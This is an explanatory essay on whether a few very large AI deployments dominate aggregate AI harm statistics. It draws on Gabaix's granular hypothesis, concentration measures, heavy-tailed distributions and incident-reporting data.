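# Do a few very large deployments dominate AI harm statistics?

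## What an AI harm average is an average of

AI harm statistics count harms that people attribute to AI, or measure their rate. These harms include driverless car crashes, frauds that use faked video, and conversations in which a chatbot feeds a delusion. Regulators, insurers and journalists use the statistics to judge how dangerous AI is and whether it is getting safer. Most of these statistics combine many companies' systems into a single number. If one system accounts for most of the use, that number may reflect almost nothing but that system, and readers can't tell this from the number alone.

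A *deployment* is one AI system that one operator offers to one body of users, such as a chatbot, a robotaxi fleet or a company's customer-service agent. Its size, or *exposure*, is how much people use it, measured in users, conversations, miles or another stated unit. Its *harm rate* is the number of harmful events divided by its exposure. The *aggregate harm rate* is the average of the deployments' harm rates, each weighted by that deployment's share of total exposure. This equals total harmful events divided by total exposure.

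### Two countries with the same harm rate

Suppose each of two countries has a thousand AI deployments that handle a total of a billion conversations a month, and 10,000 of those conversations do harm. The aggregate harm rate in both countries is 10 per million. In the first country, every deployment handles a million conversations. In the second, one deployment handles 900 million and the other 999 handle about 100,000 each.

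In the first country the aggregate is also the plain average over deployments. If one deployment's rate doubles from 10 to 20, the aggregate moves from 10 to 10.01, a change too small to notice. So when the aggregate moves visibly, the regulator can infer that many deployments have changed together or that one has become far more harmful. Deployments of equal size can still have very different rates. If 990 of them do no harm and ten have a rate of 1,000 per million, the average is still 10.

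The regulator in the second country can infer that the giant deployment's rate is at most about 11 per million, but almost nothing about the small deployments. The aggregate would be 10 if the giant deployment's rate were 11 and the small deployments' rate were 1, or if those rates were 5 and 55. If every deployment starts at 10 and the giant deployment's rate doubles, the national figure rises to 19. If the giant deployment gets a better filter, the country appears safer even if the small deployments haven't changed.

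Economists have a measure for this difference. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, studied how far the ups and downs of single large firms move a whole economy, and used the square root of the sum of squared shares, *h*, to express *concentration*. Take four deployments with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of use. The squared shares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.52, and the square root is 0.72. The *effective number*, 1/h², is the number of equal-sized deployments that would give the same concentration, here 1.9. Four deployments on paper are about two in practice. (Some writers give the sum of squares without the root under the name Herfindahl index, so it pays to check which one a source means.)

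In the first country, h is 0.032 and the effective number is 1,000; in the second, h is 0.90 and the effective number is 1.2. In Gabaix's simplest model, where every firm fluctuates independently by the same percentage, the total fluctuates by that percentage times h. If deployments all start from the same harm rate and their rates swing independently by 20 percent a year, the aggregate rate swings by 0.6 percent in the first country and 18 percent in the second.

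Real populations lie somewhere between these two, and often have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large values are common enough for a few of them to make up much of the total. The *tail exponent* ζ (zeta) measures how heavy the tail is, with lower values meaning a heavier tail. *Power Laws in Economics* (Gabaix, 2016) defines it by saying that the chance that a randomly drawn unit is larger than x is proportional to 1/x^ζ, at least above some minimum size. Units above ten times a given size are a hundred times as rare as units above that size when ζ = 2, but only ten times as rare when ζ = 1. An exponent of 1 gives *Zipf's law*, under which the second largest unit is about half the size of the largest and the third largest is about a third. The paper reports exponents close to 1 for American cities (1.03) and firms (1.06).

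If a thousand deployments followed Zipf's law exactly, the largest would have 13 percent of all use and the top ten would have 39 percent. The effective number of deployments would be only 34, and adding more would steady the average far more slowly than if they were all the same size.

### Per conversation, per user, per deployment

Weighting by exposure is a choice, and other weightings of the same data can give quite different averages. In each of the three invented deployments below, all users talk to the AI equally often and face the same risk.

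| Deployment | Users | Conversations | Harmful conversations | Harm rate per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 8,000 | 80,000 | 80 | 1 |
| Companion app | 1,000 | 100,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Customer-service agent | 1,000 | 20,000 | 240 | 12 |

If every conversation counts equally, the average is 820 harmful conversations out of 200,000, or 4.1 per thousand. This figure measures the total burden, since multiplying it by the volume of use gives the number of harmful conversations. If every user counts equally, the average drops to 2.5 per thousand, because most people use the safe chatbot and use it lightly. This is the average person's risk per conversation. If every deployment counts equally, the average rises to 6 per thousand. A regulator who licenses operators, or wants to predict how the next small product will turn out, may care most about this last figure, although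 it gives an agent with a tenth of the conversations a third of the weight.

Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that assign whole clusters of people, such as hospitals or villages, to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a fictional trial with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 over people and 3 over clusters, and both figures are correct. Kahan and colleagues favour the average over patients for a hospital programme meant to reduce deaths, but say the average over doctors may also matter for a programme meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics.

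The two kinds of average differ only when the effect depends on cluster size. The same holds for harm rates, where the exposure-weighted average minus the plain average over deployments equals the covariance of size and harm rate divided by the mean size. In the table, the smallest deployment is the most harmful, so the covariance is negative and the exposure-weighted average is 4.1, compared with a plain average of 6. A reader who sees only an aggregate harm rate therefore needs to know whether large deployments are safer or more dangerous than small ones. Kahan and colleagues show that the mixed-effects model, a common statistical tool, weights clusters by a mixture of size and internal similarity, so its output may not be an average over either people or clusters.

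Another per-user figure is the share of users affected at least once. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both this share and a per-message figure for one deployment. An estimated 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01 percent of messages did. The user figure is higher because a single flagged message is enough to count a user, while every ordinary message lowers the message figure. (Together, the two numbers imply that a flagged user sends roughly one flagged message for every seven messages the average user sends in total.) Critics will quote the user figure because it is higher, while defenders will quote the message figure. Neither is strictly a harm rate, since both measure distress among users rather than harm that ChatGPT caused.

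A rate per conversation can't be converted into a share of users affected without knowing how the events cluster in people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Privacy limits confined the study to single transcripts, so it could not show how these cases were spread among users. Suppose the rate is exactly one in a thousand and each user has a hundred conversations. If the risk is the same in every conversation, about one user in ten will have a severe case. If the cases fall on people who each have ten of them, only one user in a hundred will be affected, but much more badly.

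### Sizes, losses and reports

The heavy tail discussed so far is in the sizes of deployments. Losses per incident and the number of reports each reporter files can also be heavy-tailed, but evidence that one of these three is heavy-tailed is not evidence that another is.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a single financial scam that cost $25.6 million. If 999 other frauds had cost $1,000 each, that scam would account for 96 percent of the money lost, but a harm rate would count it as one event in a thousand. An average like this can be steady and still omit nearly everything an insurer cares about. MIT's tracker attaches severity ratings to incidents, but most published counts give a nuisance and a catastrophe equal weight. The worst loss also need not come from the largest deployment. A little-used agent with access to a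 bank's payment system could do more damage than a chatbot with a hundred million users.

Counting reports per reporting company is different again. American companies must by law report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, just over 300 companies filed reports that year, and five of them filed more than 75 percent of the total. Of the 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI, Amazon's AI division filed more than 1.1 million, after scanning the data on which it trains its models. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, relays the company's statement that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and adds that it had deliberately set a loose matching threshold, so many reports were false alarms. The reports did have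 a very heavy tail, but it came from one company's scanning policy, not from abuse of its image generator.

### Which figures have a denominator

A harm rate is a count of incidents divided by exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw incident count depends on how often harm actually occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how likely people are to notice and report harm. A change in any of these could double the count.

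Incident databases built from press reports have no denominator, so they can't give a rate of harm. The best known are the crowdsourced AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which both draw on news articles, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). The AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event into one incident, and it held 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Its editor Daniel Atherton said that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise in its counts (Booth, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that journalists may also lose interest in failures that have become routine, which would lower the counts.

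The incidents that reach a database are far from a random sample. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six successive filters: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and then the database must pick it up and classify it as within scope. Because the losses compound, a kind of harm that passes each filter 90 percent of the time reaches the database 53 percent of the time, and one that passes each filter half the time gets there in under 2 percent of cases. Harms involving large companies in the English-speaking world are the most likely to get through, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) observes. A press-based count would therefore show a few famous names at the top even if harm were spread evenly across deployments.

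Narrower catalogues have the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools. Real harm occurred in 38 percent of the records. But it occurred in 92 of the 110 records of real-world events and in only 2 of the 199 records where a researcher privately warned a vendor, so the 38 percent depends mainly on how many records of each type the search found. Kumar and colleagues state that the figure does not measure the risk of running an agent.

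Prevalence figures from AI companies have a denominator, either OpenAI's users and messages or the Claude conversations studied by Sharma and colleagues. But each figure covers a single deployment, and the company chooses what to count and how. OpenAI cautions that because these events are so rare, small changes in measurement can alter the result considerably. Companies also publish totals without a denominator. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC and Anthropic lists 15,079. OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but this doesn't show which service is safer without the number of users, the number of uploaded files and the sensitivity of each company's detectors.

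Mandatory reports to an authority are better in one respect, because they don't depend on a journalist covering the event. But companies that must report events don't necessarily have to report use. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the American road safety regulator, does not require them to state how many vehicles they run or how far these drive. NHTSA therefore publishes counts unadjusted for exposure, and it warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more of them. The NCMEC reports also lack a denominator.

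Most sources that pool many deployments have no denominator, and those with one mostly cover a single deployment, so true aggregate harm rates are rarer than the number of published figures suggests. Driverless cars in California are an exception. The state collects both collisions and autonomous miles, so Abraham and colleagues could compute a rate. For deepfakes, they used a proxy for use, the number of users who had starred eight popular software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. IIHS (2026), the American insurers' road safety institute, has asked NHTSA to require every fleet to report its monthly mileage by location, which would provide the missing denominator for cars nationally.

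## When adding more deployments does not steady the average

Unlike a poll, which becomes steadier as more people answer it, a national harm rate may hardly become steadier as more deployments enter the market. The new deployments may be too small to offset what happens at the largest. Gabaix worked out how much steadying to expect as the number of firms grows, and the same arithmetic applies to harm rates with little change.

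### From shares to swings

The aggregate swings by h times the swing of a single deployment because of how variances add. Suppose again that all deployments start from the same harm rate, and that the percentage change in each rate has standard deviation σ (sigma), called the deployment's *volatility*. Each change is an *idiosyncratic shock*, one that hits a single deployment, so the changes are uncorrelated. Each change enters the aggregate multiplied by the deployment's share, which multiplies its variance by the square of that share. The variances of uncorrelated changes add, so the variance of the aggregate is σ² times the sum of the squared shares, and its standard deviation is σh.

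With N deployments of equal size, the squared shares add up to 1/N and the standard deviation of the average is σ/√N. Gabaix puts the volatility of large American firms at 12 percent a year. In an economy of a million equal firms, their independent fluctuations would move GDP by only 0.012 percent a year, while actual GDP fluctuates by around 1 percent. Economists therefore usually look for causes that affect the whole economy, such as inflation or policy changes. A regulator who reasons the same way about a thousand deployments will interpret every visible change in the harm rate as an industry-wide trend.

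If deployments start from different harm rates, h must be computed from shares of total harm, not shares of exposure. In the earlier example, one deployment handles 90 percent of a country's conversations. If its rate is 5 per million and the small deployments' rate is 55, that deployment causes only 45 percent of the harm. Computed from harm, h is 0.45 and the effective number is 4.9, compared with 0.90 and 1.2 when computed from exposure. A volatility of 20 percent therefore moves this country's aggregate by 9 percent, rather than the 18 percent that exposure shares would imply.

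The standard deviation doesn't determine the shape of the swings. Suppose each deployment's rate doubles in one year out of 25 and is otherwise normal, giving a volatility of about 20 percent. Among a thousand equal deployments, some 40 have a bad year at any time, and the aggregate sits about 4 percent above normal, give or take 0.6. If one giant holds 90 percent of use, the aggregate stays close to normal in 24 years out of 25 and rises by 90 percent in the other. The usual band of two standard deviations, here 36 percent either way, is too wide for the normal years and too narrow for the bad one. According to Gabaix, GDP fluctuations also typically don't follow a bell curve when some firms are very large.

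### How a heavy tail slows the averaging

Unequal sizes alone barely weaken the σ/√N argument. By Gabaix's Proposition 1, if the distribution of sizes has a finite variance, the aggregate's standard deviation approaches σ/√N multiplied by √E[S²]/E[S] as N grows. Here S is the size of a randomly drawn deployment, and E[·] is an average over the distribution. This follows because √N times h is, by definition, the square root of the average squared size, divided by the average size, and both averages converge to their expected values. Inequality therefore multiplies the swings by a fixed factor, and four times as many deployments still halve them. If half the deployments are three times as large as the other half, the factor is 1.12, and a thousand deployments steady the average as well as 800 equal ones would.

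A power law with a tail exponent ζ below 2 has infinite variance. The average squared size never settles, because an occasional very large deployment pushes it up again. Proposition 2 covers this case, and Gabaix gives a rough proof that uses only the deployments' ranks by size. In suitable units, the chance that a deployment is larger than x is 1/x^ζ. Among N deployments, about one should exceed the size at which that chance is 1/N, so the largest size is about N^(1/ζ). By the same reasoning, the i-th largest size is about (N/i)^(1/ζ). If ζ is above 1, the mean size is finite and the total is about N times the mean, so the largest deployment's share of the total shrinks as N^(1/ζ)/N, or 1/N^(1−1/ζ).

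To find h, we take the square root of the sum of the squares of these sizes, then divide by the total size. The sum of squares is N^(2/ζ) times the series 1 + 1/2^(2/ζ) + 1/3^(2/ζ) and so on.

- When ζ is between 1 and 2, the series adds up to a finite number however many deployments join, so h shrinks no faster than the largest share does, as 1/N^(1−1/ζ).
- When ζ is above 2, the series keeps growing as N^(1−2/ζ), because the many small deployments together outweigh the few large ones. The powers of N then combine to give back 1/√N.
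- When ζ is exactly 1, the mean size is infinite. The average among N deployments grows as the natural logarithm of N, so the total grows as N ln N. The largest deployment has a size of about N, and its share, and h with it, shrinks as 1/ln N.

Instead of the ranks, Gabaix's full proof uses Lévy's theorem, the counterpart of the central limit theorem for quantities with infinite variance. The table shows what these rates mean in practice.

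| Tail exponent ζ | h shrinks as | Deployments needed to halve h | Typical share of the largest among a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/N^(1/2) | 4 times as many | 0.007% |
| 1.5 | 1/N^(1/3) | 8 times as many | 0.3% |
| 1.2 | 1/N^(1/6) | 64 times as many | 2% |
| 1 | 1/ln N | the square of the number (a million instead of a thousand) | 7% |

The rates apply in the limit of very large N. At an exponent of 1.2, h falls somewhat faster than its limiting rate while N is still in the thousands.

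Gabaix's own illustration is an economy of a million firms. With equal sizes, h is 0.1 percent. With sizes drawn at random under Zipf's law, the median h over many simulated economies is 12 percent. In effective numbers, the equal firms count as a million and the Zipf firms as about 69. At a volatility of 12 percent per firm, GDP would swing by 1.4 percent a year instead of 0.012 percent. (A million firms laid out exactly by Zipf's rank rule would have an h of 8.9 percent and an effective number of 126. Random draws give a more concentrated result because the top draw tends to overshoot the rule, and half the time it is more than 1.4 times as large as the rule implies.)

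These figures depend heavily on the exponent. In their textbook *Economic Networks*, Stachurski and Sargent (2022) repeated the simulation with an exponent of 1.32, which also has some support in firm data. The median h fell to 1.8 percent, which gives an effective number of about 3,100 instead of 69. They also warn that the result is sensitive to the choice of a power law. In one exercise, they instead use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, with the same mean and median as a power law with an exponent of 1.059. Among a million firms, this gives an h of about 0.9 percent, roughly a tenth of what the power law gives. Gabaix holds that a lognormal with a high enough variance would change very little. Both can be right, since a lognormal can produce a large or small h depending on its variance. But if we know only that the exponent lies between 1 and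 1.3, we can't tell whether the effective number for a million deployments is in the dozens or the thousands.

Proposition 2 also bears on an older dispute among economists about how finely to divide an economy. Horvath found that shocks to 36 sectors could move the whole economy. Dupor objected that with a hundred times as many sectors, each narrower, the swings would be ten times smaller. Gabaix answers that Dupor's reasoning holds when all units are small, and Horvath's when their sizes have a heavy tail. A cruder version of this mistake is possible with AI data. Listing one chatbot as 50 national versions raises N and lowers the computed h, but if a single update changes all 50 at once, their shocks aren't independent and the aggregate swings as much as before.

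### Slow averaging and no averaging

Physicists call a quantity *self-averaging* if its relative fluctuations vanish as the number of units grows. The pressure of a gas on a wall is an example, because so many molecules hit the wall that the pressure hardly varies. Aoki and Yoshikawa (2011) brought the term into economics in *Non-Self-Averaging in Macroeconomic Models* to criticise models that represent a whole economy by one typical agent. Their test is whether the standard deviation divided by the mean goes to zero.

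Economists sometimes overstate the effects of heavy tails. *Granular Comparative Advantage* (Gaubert and Itskhoki, 2018) lists a "failure of LLN", the law of large numbers, among the consequences of an exponent below 2, but for independent draws that law holds whenever the mean is finite, which includes every exponent above 1. Between 1 and 2, the ordinary central limit theorem fails, so the 1/√N rate and the bell curve no longer apply. Aoki and Yoshikawa also name infinite variance as a cause of non-self-averaging, and their test does give that result for a sum of sizes, because the sum's standard deviation is infinite at any N. But in an aggregate harm rate the sizes enter only as shares, which can't exceed 1, and the relative standard deviation is σh. Since h goes to zero for every ζ of 1 or more, the aggregate does settle, though it may need an impractically large number of deployments.

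Self-averaging fails in the strict sense when ζ is below 1. The total then grows as N^(1/ζ), as fast as the largest deployment, so that deployment's share does not shrink toward zero as N increases. *Statistical models for company growth*, by Wyart and Bouchaud, models a company as a sum of business units and finds that in this range a single unit makes up a sizeable fraction of the company.

The exact results come from statistical physics. Monthus and Garel collect them in an appendix to *Freezing transition of the random bond RNA model* and credit them largely to the physicist Derrida. In the limit of infinitely many deployments, the sum of the k-th powers of their shares averages Γ(k−ζ)/(Γ(k)Γ(1−ζ)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For squared shares, k is 2 and the average is 1−ζ. The sum of squared shares is also the chance that two conversations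 picked at random belong to the same deployment. At ζ = 0.5 that chance averages one half, and adding another million deployments doesn't lower it. If each deployment has a volatility of 20 percent, the aggregate then has a volatility of about 14 percent.

Even this is only an average over possible populations. Monthus and Garel show that the sum of squared shares still has a broad distribution as the number of units grows without limit, with sharp features at 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the values it takes when one, two or three equal units hold everything. *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021), a review of disordered systems, describes the same large fluctuations in Derrida's random energy model, a simplified model of a disordered magnet. Two countries with the same exponent and the same vast number of deployments could therefore differ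 greatly in concentration.

Aoki and Yoshikawa give a simpler picture of the same thing, in which someone breaks a stick in two, keeps one piece, breaks the other in the same proportion, and repeats this without end. If the leading deployment takes half the market and each later one takes half of what remains, the effective number of deployments is 3. If each takes a tenth of what remains, it is 19. The actual number of deployments is infinite in both cases, so the concentration depends only on the proportion, and is random if the proportion is random.

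In real data, there is no abrupt change at ζ = 1. With 300 deployments laid out exactly by rank, an exponent of 1.1 gives an effective number of about 35, and an exponent of 0.9 gives about 16. A real tail must also end somewhere, because no chatbot can have more users than there are people, so enough deployments would in principle steady any aggregate. But a regulator with a few hundred deployments would find it hard to tell an aggregate that steadies slowly from one that never does.

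### Chance events at a fixed rate

All of this assumes that a deployment's harm rate rises or falls for all its conversations together. If instead every conversation carries the same small, independent chance of harm, the number of harmful conversations follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Aoki and Yoshikawa use this distribution as their standard case of self-averaging. In their example, n agents who each produce events at a rate λ produce λn events in all, with a relative noise of 1/√(λn). The noise depends only on the total, so with 10,000 harmful conversations a month, both of the earlier countries have a noise of 1 percent.

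The shares cancel out of the aggregate variance. If M is the expected number of harmful events in the country, a deployment with share w has wM expected events, and its measured rate has a relative variance of 1/(wM). Multiplying by w² gives w/M, and because the shares add up to 1, the aggregate relative variance is 1/M. A large deployment has more weight in the average, but its measured rate is steadier by just enough to compensate. This also holds if the fixed rates differ between deployments.

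Concentration matters when the users of a deployment share its shocks. Gabaix makes this assumption about firms and illustrates it with the American retailer Walmart. If Walmart doubled its number of supermarkets, the company's good and bad decisions would affect the new ones too, so its percentage variance would stay the same, whereas a merger of independent supermarkets would halve it. A chatbot resembles Walmart to the extent that a new model version or a changed filter reaches all its users together. A robotaxi fleet has shared risks, such as a software fault present in every car, and independent ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of a single car.

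Even a small correlation between users' outcomes can keep the average from steadying in a very large deployment. Aoki and Yoshikawa show that if every pair of units has at least some fixed positive covariance, the relative fluctuation of the total does not shrink to zero as units are added. If any two users' outcomes have a correlation of 0.01, the average over a hundred users has a standard deviation of 14 percent of a single user's. For a million users, it is still 10 percent. Without the correlation, these figures would be 10 percent and 0.1 percent.

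When both kinds of noise are present, the relative variance of the aggregate is 1/M + σ²h². The concentration term is larger once M exceeds the effective number divided by σ². At 20 percent volatility, this takes 25 harmful events per effective deployment. The country with one giant passes this point at about 31 events, while the country with a thousand equal deployments needs 25,000. If the second country has 10,000 events, most of the noise in its rate still comes from chance variation in the count. For very rare harms, chance is the larger source of noise in every country. A country that expects four disasters a year has at least 50 percent noise in its annual count, regardless of who runs its deployments.

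### Volatility that falls with size

A deployment's conversations can all move together, be fully independent, or fall anywhere in between. Gabaix's Proposition 3 covers this range by assuming that volatility falls with size S as S^(−α). When α is 0, large deployments are as volatile as small ones, and when α is 1/2, they are fully diversified, as in the Poisson case.

Because volatility falls with size as S^(−α), a deployment's contribution to the aggregate's swings, its size times its volatility, is proportional to S^(1−α). If sizes have a tail exponent of ζ, these contributions have a higher exponent, ζ/(1−α), and so a lighter tail. The argument about ranks then applies to the contributions. For ζ above 1, the aggregate's swings shrink as N^(−α′), where α′ is the smaller of 1−(1−α)/ζ and 1/2. Under Zipf's law, α′ equals α, apart from a logarithm. Gabaix explains this with two countries,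 one with twice as many firms as the other. Its top firms are also twice as large, so their volatility is multiplied by 2^(−α). Since the top firms determine the swings of GDP, GDP volatility is multiplied by the same factor.

By the formula, diversification restores the usual 1/√N rate only if α is at least 1−ζ/2. Under Zipf's law (ζ = 1), that minimum is 1/2, which requires full diversification. At ζ = 1.5, it is 1/4.

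*Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) estimates α at about 0.2 for listed American firms. At that value, a firm a thousand times as large as another is about a quarter as volatile, whereas full diversification would make it one thirty-second as volatile. Gabaix suspects that the true α is closer to 0, because small listed firms are more volatile than small firms in general.

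An α between 0 and 1/2 could arise because a large firm's own business units differ greatly in size. Wyart and Bouchaud assume that these units fluctuate independently but have heavy-tailed sizes. Proposition 2 then applies within the company, so if the units' exponent μ is between 1 and 2, α is 1−1/μ. A μ of 1.25 gives an α of 0.2. The same could hold for an AI model that one operator sells to many businesses, each with its own settings and safeguards. Swings in its harm rate would then depend mainly on its few largest customers. Moran and colleagues show that in Wyart and Bouchaud's model, companies of equal size can differ greatly in volatility, because some spread their sales over many similar units, some have many units but sell nearly everything through one or two, and some have only a handful of units. By analogy, a deployment's size would be a poor guide to how much its harm rate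 might swing.

### Knowing the sizes and knowing only their distribution

In Proposition 2, Gabaix assumes that we know the distribution of a country's firm sizes, for example that they follow Zipf's law, but not the size of any firm. This makes h uncertain, because it depends on how large the top few firms happen to be. It equals the shrinking term, such as 1/ln N, multiplied by a random factor whose spread stays the same however large N becomes. Anyone with a list of firm sizes can compute h directly, without a tail exponent or a simulation.

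A regulator can calculate h almost exactly from total usage and the usage of the largest few deployments, without a full list. In the country with one giant, the sum of squared shares is 0.81, and the 999 small deployments contribute 0.00001 of it. Even a careful estimate of the tail exponent from the small deployments would not determine h that precisely.

When deployment sizes are unknown, a forecast depends on whether it uses the typical or the average sum of squared shares. Moran and colleagues found that Gabaix had overlooked a gap between the two when the exponent is between 1 and 2. The average is far higher because rare cases in which a handful of units hold nearly everything account for most of it, as *Compositional Growth Models* (2024) also explains. At an exponent of 1.5, going from a thousand deployments to a million lowers the typical h tenfold, but it lowers the square root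 of the average sum of squares only 5.6-fold. Stachurski and Sargent take the median of their simulated values, which describes the usual case. A forecaster worried about a market with one dominant system should also report how often the simulations produce such a market.

Knowing how deployments grow may not be enough to predict h either. Suppose two chatbots start with no users, and each new user picks one with a probability proportional to its current number of users plus one. This is a Pólya process, which Aoki and Yoshikawa cite as a case where the outcome depends on history. As the number of users grows without limit, each chatbot's share converges, but the final share is equally likely to be anywhere between nothing and the whole market. The rule therefore doesn't determine h, which can only be calculated from the usage figures afterwards.

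### Four conditions for the result

The claim that a few deployments can drive an aggregate harm rate, however many others there are, depends on four conditions. One is that deployment sizes are heavy-tailed, with an exponent below 2. For a given country and year, any set of sizes with a large h is enough, but without a heavy tail h would shrink at the ordinary rate as more deployments were added.

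Volatility must also not fall too fast with size. In Gabaix's terms, α must stay below 1−ζ/2. To check this, a regulator would need the harm rates of both large and small deployments over several periods, with enough events in each to distinguish real changes from chance variation.

Adding deployments steadies the average only if their shocks are largely independent. A *common shock*, such as a fault in a model that many operators use, moves the aggregate whatever the value of h. If common shocks alone would move every deployment's rate by 10 percent a year, the aggregate's swings would grow from 0.6 to 10 percent in the country with a thousand equal deployments, but only from 18 to about 21 percent in the country with one giant. So a volatile aggregate is not by itself evidence of concentration.

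Finally, each deployment's share of use must stay constant over the period, because σh treats it as fixed. Suppose a deployment with a rate of 1 per million has 90 percent of use and one with a rate of 20 per million has the other 10 percent. If the riskier deployment's share doubles to 20 percent, the aggregate rises from 2.9 to 4.8 per million, although neither deployment's rate has changed.

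## What economists found when they tested the idea on firms

The *granular hypothesis* is Gabaix's claim that shocks to individual large firms explain much of an economy's fluctuation. Economists can test it with records of nearly every firm in a country over many years, which nobody has for AI deployments. Their estimates of individual firms' contribution range from under a tenth of the variance to nearly two thirds, partly because some studies have better data and partly because the studies do not all report percentages of the same quantity.

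### The prediction and the regression

Gabaix first asked whether large firms could move the American economy enough to matter. He measured firm volatility as the standard deviation of yearly growth among the 100 largest listed firms, which was 12 percent for both sales and sales per employee. Concentration h, based on sales relative to GDP, was 5.3 percent in 2008. Multiplying the two gives swings of 0.6 percent a year in the economy's productivity. Firms also use more labour and capital when productivity rises, which amplifies the effect on GDP. The amplification factor is 1.5, 1.8 or 4.5 in three standard models, and Gabaix used the average, 2.6, to predict GDP volatility of 1.7 percent. The lowest and highest factors would have given 1.0 and 2.9 percent. In the average country h is 22 percent, and the same calculation gives GDP volatility of 6.8 percent.

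Parts of this calculation don't carry over to harm rates. Firms sell to each other, so their sales add up to about twice GDP, whereas shares of harm add up to 1. This means 1/h² is not an effective number of firms. Harm rates also aren't amplified by extra labour or capital, so the comparable prediction for AI is σh.

A prediction of the right size doesn't show that large firms caused any actual recession, so Gabaix tested whether shocks to the top 100 firms tracked growth in GDP per person from 1952 to 2008. He measured each firm's shock as the growth in its sales per employee minus the group's average, and combined the shocks into one yearly series. Shocks from the same year and the year before accounted for 24 percent of the variance in growth, and adding one more year raised this to 35 percent. These figures are adjusted R², which includes a deduction for the number of variables used.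 Comparing each firm with its own industry raised the figures to 33 and 48 percent. The often quoted "one third" summarises this range.

The clearest case is the ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970. The company's sales had equalled 2.5 percent of GDP in 1969. In 1970 its sales per employee fell by about 20 percent relative to its industry, which directly reduced GDP by 0.5 percent. GDP growth was 3 points below average that year, so the direct effect explains a sixth of the shortfall. If the economy amplified the shock threefold, as the regressions suggest, the strike explains half.

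The result for 1974 is harder to interpret. General Motors accounted for 91 percent of that year's measured large-firm shock, but Gabaix lists the cause as a higher oil price, which hurt sales of cars with poor mileage. This shock was common to many firms, but the series counted it as specific to General Motors because the company suffered more than the rest of its industry. The fit persists when the regression also includes oil and monetary shocks, but Gabaix calls the results provisional because there is no general method for determining whether large firms moved the economy or the reverse.

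### What the French 80 percent measures

Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Méjean (2014), in *Firms, Destinations, and Aggregate Fluctuations*, had far better data, with the sales of 1.6 million French firms from 1990 to 2007, covering more than 90 percent of the country's total. They split each firm's sales growth in each country into a part shared by all French firms in that sector selling there and a part specific to the firm. Their best-known result is that the firm-specific part accounts for 80 percent of aggregate fluctuations. Leung, Karasik and Tomlin (2016), in *Firm-specific Shocks and Aggregate Fluctuations in the Canadian Manufacturing Sector*, cite the figure as 80 percent of the annual variation in French sales.

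In the original, the 80 percent is a ratio of standard deviations. The standard deviation of the firm-specific part is 80 percent of that of total sales growth, and the standard deviation of the common part is 53 percent. Squaring these ratios gives shares of the variance, about 64 percent for the firm-specific part and 28 percent for the common part. The remaining 8 percent arises because the two parts tend to rise and fall together.

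Most of that 64 percent comes from correlations between firms' shocks, which are also not part of the mechanism in σh. Di Giovanni and colleagues call the contribution of these correlations *linkages* and separate it from the *direct effect*, which is what the shocks would contribute if they were uncorrelated. The standard deviation of the direct effect is 26 percent of that of the whole firm-specific part, so the direct effect accounts for about 7 percent of the firm-specific variance and only 4 percent of the variance of total sales growth. The paper's abstract describes linkages as about three times as important as the direct effect, but this also compares standard deviations. The ratio of variances is roughly 14 to 1.

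The direct effect does depend on concentration. Its standard deviation would have been 13 times smaller if all sales had been of equal size. But small correlations between firms can outweigh the direct effect, because a hundred firms have a hundred variances and 4,950 pairs. The same can happen among the users of one deployment. Gabaix found average correlations of 0.02 to 0.07 among the top 100 American firms and concluded that most firm-level variation is idiosyncratic. In the French data, 98.7 percent of the variation in individual growth rates is likewise specific to the firm, but the small part that firms share can still dominate variation in the total.

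Supply chains are one source of these correlations. If a supplier becomes less productive, its customers pay more for their inputs and sell less. Di Giovanni and colleagues found that sectors that buy more from each other also have more correlated firm-specific shocks. The relationship is modest (a correlation of 0.29), and they acknowledge that shared local labour markets could have a similar effect.

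Another source is differences in how firms react to the same event, as in the General Motors case. *From Macro to Micro* (2023) splits exporters' growth into the average firm's growth and a remainder due to large firms, and finds a correlation of 0.55 between the two. Large exporters react more strongly to common shocks, so subtracting the average leaves part of the shocks' effect in the remainder. To test for this, di Giovanni and colleagues let a firm's sensitivity vary with its size, age, research spending, patents, exports and debt. The 80 percent figure then fell to 65 percent, which in terms of variance is a fall from 64 to 42 percent.

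Kim (2022) points out in *Clustered Origins* that subtracting an average can also hide correlation, because the deviations from it are nearly uncorrelated by construction even if the true shocks are not. Kim estimates that firm-specific shocks that move together within industries contributed about 10 percent of American GDP volatility two decades ago, and that their share has since risen to about 25 percent.

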